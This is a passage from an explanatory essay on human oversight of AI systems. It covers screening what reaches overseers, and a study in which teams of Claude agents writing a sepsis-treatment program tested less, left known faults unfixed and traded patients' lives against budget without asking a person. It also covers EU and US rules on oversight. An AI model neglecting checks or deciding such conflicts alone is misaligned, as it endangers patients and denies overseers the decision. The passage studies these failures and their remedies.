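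An employer can ease the dilemma by changing which requests reach the overseer. The check could block requests it classifies as dangerous, allow those it classifies as safe, and pass on only the cases it can't classify. If those were one request in twenty, she would receive 12 an hour instead of 240, and have five minutes for each instead of 15 seconds. Real harms would still be rare, so she would need planted cases to stay in practice. She should also see a random sample of what the check allowed, since a check that can't detect a breach of confidence will allow it.

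It seems reasonable to let software block actions freely, but to be much slower to let it approve actions that affect people who never agreed to them. A person can still review an action that software has blocked, usually with only a delay, whereas nobody has had a chance to refuse a harmful action that software allowed.

A catch rate also means little on questions where reasonable people may disagree, such as whether a student's privacy outweighs a journalist's interest in a story, because there is no agreed list of right answers to score the software against. A person's attention would be more useful on these questions than on decisions that software makes better.

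### Agents that leave the checking to one another

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that agents can check each other when one supervisor can't check fifty of them. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The patient records were synthetic.

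The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 patients, and so catching half the cases at best. The agents had to trade lives against money.

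Teams made that trade less safely. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two. Mythos teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they had found it. Across all the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

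Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that an agent that would fix a fault when working alone leaves it when working in a team. The term describes the agents' behaviour and implies nothing about their feelings. The explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers told the AI model that labelled the transcripts how each run had turned out, which may have led it to find more neglect in the runs that went badly.

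Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. Escalation triggers could fail in the same way, because an agent that never runs the whole program has nothing to report.

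Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over ordinary teams, though the effect varied across models. Combining the lead with a written statement of the safety requirements was the most reliable remedy, with a gain of about 32 points. The statement alone seems to have worked by making agents' separate decisions more cautious; it did not make them test more.

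In another task, a news recommender had to choose between popularity and accuracy. The gaps were smaller there, and diffusion explained them less well. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at three points. So an organisation can't use a model's good behaviour on one task to predict how a team of copies will behave on the next. All five were Claude models, so other companies' agents may differ.

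A supervisor of fifty agents should not assume that they give her fifty extra checks on the work. A safety lead would give her one agent to question, though she might also relax because the lead exists. The most important decision in the sepsis task, how many deaths to accept to save money, was one that no agent should have made. The experiment included no human supervisor, but a rule that agents must stop and ask when their goals conflict could have brought that decision to one once, at the beginning, when she would have had time to think about it.

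### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring and lending. As Baum and colleagues describe it, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. According to Mitchell and colleagues, they must also be able to stay alert to automation bias. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Article 14 mainly binds the companies that provide such systems, while Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

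These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports.

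Baum and colleagues read Article 14 as requiring effective oversight, so approval by a reviewer who would approve anything seems contrary to the law's purpose. But most of the listed duties concern what a person must be *able* to do. A bank could buy a system with clear displays and a stop button, train its reviewers well, and still allow them only 15 seconds per applicant. The better reading is that someone with 15 seconds isn't able to monitor anything, but a regulator would have to prove it, and the approval log would look much the same whether or not the reviewer was able to monitor the system. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 does not limit how much one person may oversee or require seeded tests.

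American policy on autonomous weapons is looser. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A department summary adds that anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, stresses that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and argues that human judgement belongs in the decision to authorise force before a weapon is deployed. One decision could then cover many weapons, as in Miller's exception for mass attacks, whether or not it was made carefully. The design rule requires only that a weapon allow its operator to exercise judgement, so a weapon can satisfy it even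 if she never does. The duty of care guards better against ritual approval, since a commander who signs a list without reading it is hardly taking care.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which seems sensible after Minab.

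The directive's 2023 sentence on human judgement may not last. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The same order reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

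Congress has considered putting that principle into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes provisions in the annual defence bill that would require human judgement and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". But the bill does not set a standard for human judgement, so a signature may be enough to comply. Lawmakers could instead ask how long reviewers have for each decision and how many planted mistakes they catch.
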